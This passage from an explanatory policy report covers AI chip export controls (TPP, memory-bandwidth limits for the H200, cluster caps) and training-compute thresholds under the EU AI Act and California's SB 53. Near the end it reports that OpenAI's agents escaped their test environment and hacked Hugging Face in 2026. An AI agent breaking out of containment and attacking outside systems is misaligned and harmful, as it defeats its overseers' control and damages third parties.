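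IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. One was to control any data-centre chip whose package contained controlled memory, which would have needed no new threshold. The other was to use memory bandwidth as a measure alongside TPP and performance density. Defense Department specialists had considered a similar addition to the computer controls in 2000.

Instead, officials first acted against the H20 by letter, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered chips with matching memory or link bandwidth. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, Becher (2025) reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 still required a licence in December 2025, according to IFP, and Chinese regulators had by then banned its import.

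### The 2026 rule for the H200

In January 2026 the published rules began using memory bandwidth, though to limit which chips could receive lenient treatment. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so TPP and performance density do not distinguish the two chips. But the H200 has six stacks of newer memory instead of five, and 43 percent more bandwidth. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a summary on JD Supra.

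The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Officials consider an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 Gbyte/s. Otherwise they normally refuse it. The bandwidth figure includes HBM and separate memory chips. An exporter can leave out memory that the chip reaches over its external links only if the figure for those links already includes it.

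The limits closely fit the chips that the president named, according to figures from the data-centre company Introl. The H200 is at about three-quarters of each limit. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1 percent below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 Gbyte/s. Officials seem to have chosen the limits to cover products they already wanted to release. CTP limits had also followed popular products, such as the eight-processor computers that prompted the 28,000 MTOPS level of October 2000.

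The rule also sets conditions unrelated to speed. Sales of a product to China cannot exceed half of its sales in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment and confirm its specifications, including link bandwidth, which the rule does not cap. This testing is a change from CTP, which relied on the manufacturer's own figures, but the laboratory still confirms theoretical performance rather than speed on a chosen program.

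As of December 2026, the main chip controls are still based on TPP and performance density, with no general memory-bandwidth threshold above which a processor needs a licence. Bandwidth can determine whether officials consider a sale to China at all, and HBM sold separately is still controlled.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first limited deliveries in August, after the Chinese government began to issue its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

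### Server processors above the limits

The TPP limits also apply to some general-purpose processors, or CPUs, which run ordinary software on servers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, checked more than 900 chip products against the rules and found that three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might require a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to require notice.

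CSET thinks the government probably did not intend the limits to cover CPUs. Officials left CPUs off their list of the chip types they had in mind, although a separate control on much slower chips did include them. CPUs have reached the limits because designers are adding units that multiply matrices. A CPU that can run an AI model itself avoids the delay of moving data to and from a separate AI chip.

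AI chip manufacturers usually publish a chip's TOPS, but CPU makers rarely do, so CSET had to calculate it by multiplying the operations per core in each cycle by the number of cores and the clock rate. This requires choosing a clock rate, because a modern processor has a guaranteed base rate but can run faster when power and cooling allow.

Suppose a server processor has 64 cores and an area of 1,500 square millimetres, and each core does 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At a base rate of 1.9 GHz, its TPP is 1,992 and its density 1.3, so the controls do not apply. At a boost rate of 2.9 GHz, its TPP is 3,041 and its density 2.0, so the exporter must give notice. CSET used the boost rate for all cores where it could find one, because the rule requires the highest theoretically possible speed. Like CTP for most processors, the calculation assumes the data are already in registers and memory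 never causes a delay.

In the 1990s, Silicon Graphics workstations and then the Power Mac G4 crossed limits that officials had designed for supercomputers. The CPU problem looks similar, though this comparison is an inference. A common product gains a new arithmetic unit, and its rating enters a range meant for specialized machines. The cases differ in two important ways. These CPUs can run AI models, and cloud companies such as Alibaba and Naver have promoted or adopted them for that purpose, whereas the G4's vector unit did not help with 64-bit simulations. The 2023 rule also exempts chips below a TPP of 4,800 that companies do not design or market for data centres, which keeps most desktop computers out of the controls.

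A few consumer products exceeded even that level. The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia sold a version for China, the 4090D, with 11 percent fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700. CSET expects that manufacturers could modify CPUs similarly by disabling the matrix units. Intel had already shown this was practical by permanently disabling a vector unit in a line of desktop processors.

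CSET asked the government to decide whether it wanted to control CPUs and to specify how exporters should calculate a CPU's TOPS. Its concern was partly commercial, since Chinese customers who feared losing access to American CPUs could switch to domestic designs. Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue from China.

### Limits on whole clusters

A limit on individual chips does not stop a buyer from connecting thousands of permitted ones, so the October 2022 rule separately controlled chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer. KPMG (2022) quotes the rule's definition of a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Equipment 6.5 feet high covering a floor of 80 by 80 feet would fill that volume.

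The definition gives a 32-bit operation half the weight of a 64-bit one, as TPP does. It sets no threshold for shorter numbers, so a system that could do only 16-bit arithmetic would not qualify at any speed. It also limits the volume a system can occupy instead of measuring the connections between its machines. Machines that are close together are usually easier to connect well, but the rule would count all the machines in a poorly connected room and could miss a well-connected system in a larger building.

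This control covered the H20 even when the chip limits did not. It extends to chips on a lower control list, which begins at 8 TOPS according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and the H20 reaches 296 TOPS. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would make a supercomputer. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million, which they would have had to spread over roughly 500 data centres to stay within the rule. IFP considered this unlikely because AI companies benefit from putting their chips together.

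The figure of 2,700 depends on what counts as a 32-bit operation. It implies 74 teraflops per chip, which is the H20's speed in the TF32 format. TF32 numbers occupy 32 bits in memory, but the chip multiplies them with only 19 bits of precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 does 44 teraflops, so a supercomputer would take about 4,500 H20s. Lawrence had found a similar ambiguity in PDR.

The government's new cluster limit, set in TPP, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals 758 H200s or about 5,070 H20s. Data centres that already exceed the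 limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The 1984 arrangement with Japan also kept users from embargoed countries off machines abroad, but officials at the time could list every supercomputer. The 2026 rule has to cover any cloud company with foreign customers.

The new limit also reverses CTP's exclusion of computers joined by ordinary networks. The 2026 rule combines a group of data centres if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even over long distances. This removes the old advantage of connecting machines with a commercial network, but it creates a new argument over which data centres work as one. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises such companies, suggests they consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

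Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters but did not restrict them. The requirement covered any cluster in a single data centre that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training and had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order did not specify a word length, although an H100 cluster needed about 101,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits and only about 50,500 at 8 bits. Both CTP and TPP would have required an adjustment for word length. The network condition was a sharp cutoff, so two clusters with the same chips could fall on opposite sides of it because one had slightly slower connections. But a developer with 100,000 chips had little reason to slow its network just to avoid sending a report, whereas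 Nvidia had an entire market to gain by slowing the A100's links.

Some proposals for international treaties would go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed limiting the computation used to run any AI system to 10^20 FLOP/s, more than 6,000 times the institute's threshold. The institute wants to prevent dangerous training in secret, which someone could do slowly on modest equipment, while Aguirre's cap limits the power of a system in operation.

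At peak speed, 16 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A treaty that aims to prevent a particular amount of training would therefore need to limit either the running time or the total number of operations.

### A filter or a design target

Supporters of peak-rate limits can point out that the limits require little information, since an exporter can usually calculate TPP from a data sheet without knowing what the buyer will run. The limits have also forced Nvidia to sell slower chips to China. IFP argues that Chinese companies would have made faster progress with full access to American chips, and quotes the head of DeepSeek as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. IFP favours stricter controls, but DeepSeek had no obvious reason to overstate their effect.

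The opposing view is that with a published number, designers know exactly what to avoid. CSET names six chips that Nvidia adapted for China after October 2022, along with Chinese versions of three Intel products. Each change to the rules also took time, during which companies could buy large numbers of the older designs. In 1999, some makers of desktop computers had similarly removed features to stay below 2,000 MTOPS.

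A control can still work when companies design products to meet its limit. Removing 11 percent of a games card's cores makes it slower at AI calculations, which is the purpose of the limit. The A800's slower links, by contrast, did not reduce its calculation speed. The H20 fell between these cases because its low TPP was a serious handicap for training but often no handicap for inference. The control is therefore less effective when a designer can reduce what the rule measures without losing much that the buyer needs.

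Customers can also make up for slower chips by buying more. IFP argues that when a company can connect many chips, the speed of each one has limited strategic importance and computing power per dollar matters more. It estimated that a Chinese laboratory with unrestricted access to H200s could match an American training cluster of B300s for about 50 percent more money. In 2000, GAO reported much the same about clusters of ordinary computers. The current controls address this by limiting total sales and whole data centres, which the CTP controls never did.

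## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Laws for AI developers impose duties when a model's training compute passes a threshold. Training compute is the total number of operations the developer performed to train the model, whereas Composite Theoretical Performance measured a computer's speed.

### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (quoted in Osogami 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated*). General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and the language models behind chatbots are the main example. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, collect information about serious incidents and ensure adequate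 cybersecurity (Pistillo and Villalobos 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). These duties have applied since August 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), a September survey of such rules, lists the threshold as in force.

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets California's threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A developer of a model above the threshold must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The state's Attorney General enforces civil penalties for violations.

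New York's law also uses 10^26 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has enacted a law as well. All three states' laws cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110.

These duties are lighter than an export control. Officials could refuse a licence for a computer, but a developer can still release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in California. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If the threshold covers a harmless model by mistake, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, whereas a manufacturer could lose a sale because of a CTP error.

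### A count of work done

CTP rated a computer's theoretical maximum speed, which a manufacturer could calculate before building the machine. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer's computers performed to train a model, regardless of their speed.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each sustain 40 percent of a 10^15 FLOP/s peak. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table shows how long other numbers of the same chips would take.

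| Chips | Sustained speed in FLOP/s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^17 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Unlike a limit on speed, a threshold for training compute applies equally to all three clusters, because a model that takes 10^25 operations to train takes that many on any of them. In practice, the smallest cluster may never reach 10^26 operations, since its owner would probably replace the chips within eight years.

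Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington research centre CSIS, expands the "FLOPs" in US bills as floating-point operations per second. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP/s would be about 35 million times El Capitan's peak speed, so no developer would have to report anything.

The law counts the operations performed in training, which avoids several faults of CTP. Memory and interconnect speeds affect how long training takes but not how many operations it needs. Computers A and B, which had the same CTP although B's memory was 16 times as fast, would perform the same number of operations on the same dot products, but A would take 16 times as long. The count is also the same whether the developer joins its chips with a proprietary network or an ordinary one.

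The thresholds also make no adjustment for word length, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. This matters less for a count of operations than for a measure of speed. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may run twice as fast, but training the model still takes about the same number of multiplications. It could matter more that the AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", as the revoked US order did. Read literally, the AI Act would not count training done with integers.

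A developer knows a model's exact training compute only when training ends, but it has to plan and pay for the chips well in advance. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that they will reach it.

### How developers estimate the count

Developers seldom count every operation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

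operations = number of chips × running time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips sustain, so estimates of training compute must again account for the gap between peak and sustained performance. If the developer with 10,000 chips ignored utilisation, it would report 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used 10^25. If it assumed 50 percent utilisation instead of the true 40 percent, its estimate would be a quarter too high.

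The peak also has to match the word length the developer used. For an H100, multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation figure measured against the 16-bit peak would double the estimate.

The other method starts from the model and needs no hardware figures. For each token of training text, the computer multiplies and adds once per weight to produce a prediction, which takes two operations. Working out how to change each weight takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate for a standard language model:

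operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

Osogami applies this to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The result is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold and below California's.

Each method provides a check on the other. If the 10,000 chips had trained this model in 120 days, their utilisation would have been 35 percent, so a developer that claimed 70 percent would have made a mistake somewhere.

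In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so an estimate of training compute should count only those. If a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion per token, counting all of them would make the estimate 20 times too high.

The guidelines allow any method that a provider judges accurate to within 30 percent. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Specialists said in 1997 that a computer's performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two, a much larger error. But the 30 percent margin covers only the error in counting operations, not how well the count predicts what a model can do.

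Officials also have less information to check the figures against than they had under CTP, because developers often keep a model's size and training data secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

Cloud companies' billing records could help measure training compute, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. They don't cover a developer that owns its chips or spreads its work over several companies. The H100 chip has counters that record floating-point operations, but Ansari points out that they were designed for finding faults and that software can access them. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become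 common.

### Why the count once tracked capability

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the number of operations used to train it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when European legislators drafted the AI Act. At the time, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. More operations meant training a larger model on more text, which consistently made it more capable.

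A further reason, according to Osogami, is that most large language models share one basic design, the Transformer, and differ mainly in their size and amount of training data. CTP, too, had worked best for computers of similar design.

Training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability because developers have found ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so an old model and a new one often have no useful test in common. The paper uses overlapping results to put models and tests on one scale, much as two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings. This method does not assume in advance how capability grows with time or training compute.

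At that rate, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP falls quickly:

| Years later | FLOP needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A developer could therefore almost immediately match the original model using less compute than California's threshold, and after about 15 months could match it using less than the European threshold.

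The calculation assumes that the improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains why they may not. He gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If many innovations work this way, a developer with a small budget gets less than the sixfold improvement, and the figures at the bottom of the table are too low.

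Better data can also make a model more useful without increasing its training compute. The formula based on weights and tokens gives the same total for a trillion tokens of carefully chosen textbooks as for a trillion tokens of repeated advertisements, although the textbooks would produce a much more useful model. Training compute doesn't account for the quality of the software and data used in training, much as CTP didn't account for the buyer's software.

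### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability.

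*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a clarification that the total includes the training that follows pre-training. Anthropic therefore did not reach the low figure by leaving out the later stages. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out that the company's largest models used more.

This is a serious problem for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is supposed to pick out the most powerful models. Some models that were the best available when they appeared fell below it, so California's duties to publish information about a frontier model would not apply to them, even if the company had to comply for a larger model. The problem is smaller for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can still far exceed it.

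backslashN draws a broader conclusion about treaties. Some proposals assume that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters matter and there are more of them to watch. With the chips from the earlier example, a developer could train such a model in under 29 days on 100,000 chips, or in under 289 days on 10,000.

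### Models built from other models

A developer can build on an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos examined ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in its recorded training compute. They want to keep thresholds and suggest a correction for each method.

| Method | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on special data | Performance rises about 2% once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original | Count it above 15% |
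| Model reuse | Uses one model to help train another | Saves up to about 90% of the compute | Allow for a tenfold saving |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | Saves 20 to 76% | Add the saving back |

In distillation, a common form of reuse, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model, which give it more guidance than ordinary text does. Suppose a developer distils a student with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training it from scratch to the same standard would have taken 3 × 10^25. The student's training falls below the European threshold, but under the suggested correction regulators would multiply its compute by ten, which would put it above.

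Under the most favourable estimate of the savings from expansion, a developer could use 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, also just below the threshold, to produce the equivalent of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The corrections in both examples are rough, since the researchers note that the experiments behind them were not designed to measure savings in compute. A uniform tenfold correction would also overstate the compute behind a student model that had learned little from its teacher, the same weakness that CTP's fixed coefficients had.

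The laws deal with part of the problem by adding together the compute used in different stages of development. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would therefore exceed California's threshold of 10^26. The AI Act refers to a "cumulative" amount, and its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, mention pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

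Adding up compute across training stages is harder when different companies carry them out. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the AI Act counts a teacher model's training when the teacher was below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training.

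Later stages have also become a larger share of the work. Epoch AI lists synthetic data, distillation, reward models (which score another model's answers during its training) and training for step-by-step reasoning. These can all use a lot of compute and add to a model's abilities, but regulatory frameworks often leave them out.

### Computing after the training is over

A developer can also improve results without increasing training compute, by spending more operations each time the model answers a question. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a programming problem, and a user can test each solution automatically. If the model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent. Models can also use the extra operations to write out longer chains of reasoning, or to work as agents that use tools and keep notes.

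Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. In Ansari's example, a capability requires 10^26 training operations if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold.

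The substitution is most attractive to someone who needs few answers. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and the model trained with less compute needs 1,000 times as many, or 2 × 10^17. The developer saved 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training, so its total compute would be higher only after about 500 million answers. A company with a popular chatbot might pass that number in days and would usually prefer to train the better model. A group looking for one flaw in a piece of software would need far fewer answers. The thresholds therefore miss the kind of concentrated use that had worried export officials.

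None of the thresholds in Ansari's survey accounts for these operations, which are difficult to count. Osogami explains that it is unclear where one run ends, because an agent can store a result and use it in a later run, and several people can run copies of a model on the same problem without knowing about each other. An agent that keeps learning also blurs the line between training and use. He proposes limiting how many steps an agent can take without human approval. An agent's actions are easier to observe than its operations, but such a limit would require approval for a long series of harmless steps and might not for a short series of dangerous ones.

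Another possibility is to make the companies that run models responsible. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use AI models, and found that 15 already had their technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a government determined to evade it. A company can also do little about a model that people have downloaded to their own machines.

### The argument over compute as a proxy

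Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number is likely to miss the models that matter. She noted, for example, that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. By the formula based on weights and tokens, training Llama 3 8B used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and training Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24, more than five times as much. She wrote that thresholds "completely ignored" many techniques that improve performance without adding to training compute.

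Hooker recommends thresholds that change as technology develops, and tests for specific risks. Osogami accepts much of her criticism but replies that researchers currently have no better way than training compute to evaluate models for the risk of human extinction.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use training compute only to identify models that deserve attention and to require notification, evaluations and risk assessments for them. The results of those tests, rather than the number of operations, would help determine what precautions a developer had to take. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures as the technology and the market change.

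Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold has to do. Hooker's comparison of Llama and Falcon shows that compute can rank two models in the wrong order. This is acceptable in a filter if both models fall on the same side of the threshold, as these did, or if the weaker one only has to take an unnecessary test. It is unacceptable if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because no one is then required to test it. Kaplan's statement about Claude therefore weakens the case for a filter at 10^26 more than any number of examples of large models that turned out to be weak.

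Unlike a test of capability, a compute threshold can be applied before a model exists, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. This lets regulators have safeguards ready. Ansari adds that large training runs need buildings, power and specialized chips, which are easier to detect than an idea or a dataset. Both advantages shrink as training requires fewer operations.

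Sandra Wachter, a law professor quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, warned in 2024 that the European threshold encourages developers to stay below it without making their models less dangerous. Nvidia similarly designed its A800 chip to stay below the export-control threshold, but it stood to lose an entire market, while an AI developer above the European threshold mainly faces more testing and reporting. Anthropic's models are not evidence of such avoidance, since using fewer operations also saves money.

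Leading developers have begun to discuss a measure closer to capability than training compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and pause at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and researchers often express it as perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity.

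Unlike training compute, loss reflects improvements in a developer's algorithms and data. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as a limit. It is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with equal loss could end up with very different abilities. As with a benchmark, officials would also need to know which text the developer used to measure loss and make sure the model had not already seen it.

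### Changing the number

Regulators can respond to a weakening proxy by moving the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and no known model above 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no known model at that time. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. As Epoch AI observes, regulators must either cope with many more models or raise the threshold. Researchers cited by Ansari recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly.

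Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, because a capability that was dangerous when it took 10^26 operations to produce is no less dangerous when it takes a sixth as many. A regulator therefore cannot use a single threshold both to supervise only the leading developers, which requires raising it as training runs grow, and to supervise every model with a given capability, which requires lowering it. The export officials of the 1990s had not faced this conflict, since progress in computers gave them a reason only to raise their limits.

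Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They expected a threshold set at one-tenth of that run's compute to cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would keep the regulator's work manageable. However, a model would fall below the threshold once larger ones appeared, even though its abilities had not changed.

The laws give officials different powers to adjust.

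| Law | Who can change the threshold | Can officials cover a model below it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, by a decision about that model |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | No |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A state agency, from 2027 | Only some versions of a covered model |

The Commission can account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware when it revises the threshold, but the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, and can extend this to six. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by 59 percent in six months. Congress's 180-day waiting period had caused a similar problem for CTP.

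The power to designate a single model is a better way to correct errors in ranking. If a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^25, the Commission can cover it without also covering every weak model trained with the same amount of compute. It can consider test results, the number of users and the model's design, among other things. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. CTP had no equivalent way to cover a computer that the formula underrated. But the Commission has to find out about a model before it can designate it, and the developer of a model below the threshold has no duty to report that the model may be dangerous.

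According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's definition by regulation and excluded models below the compute threshold. With a fixed definition, developers know whether the law covers them, and no official can extend it without a vote. However, the legislature has to act whenever the threshold goes out of date.

An early draft of SB 1047 would instead have covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell sixfold each year, the rule would have covered models trained with as little as 2.8 × 10^24 operations by 2026, without anyone changing the number. The final bill dropped this wording, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the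 cost and number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks.

A model can also meet the compute threshold and still cause an incident that the law does not cover. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's separate reporting threshold. That threshold depends on the kind of harm, so a lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable.

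In November California published recommendations for a stricter law, including baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and after release, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes authority to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Standards for all companies would not need a compute threshold to determine who must comply, but legislators would still have to decide how much testing to require of small developers.
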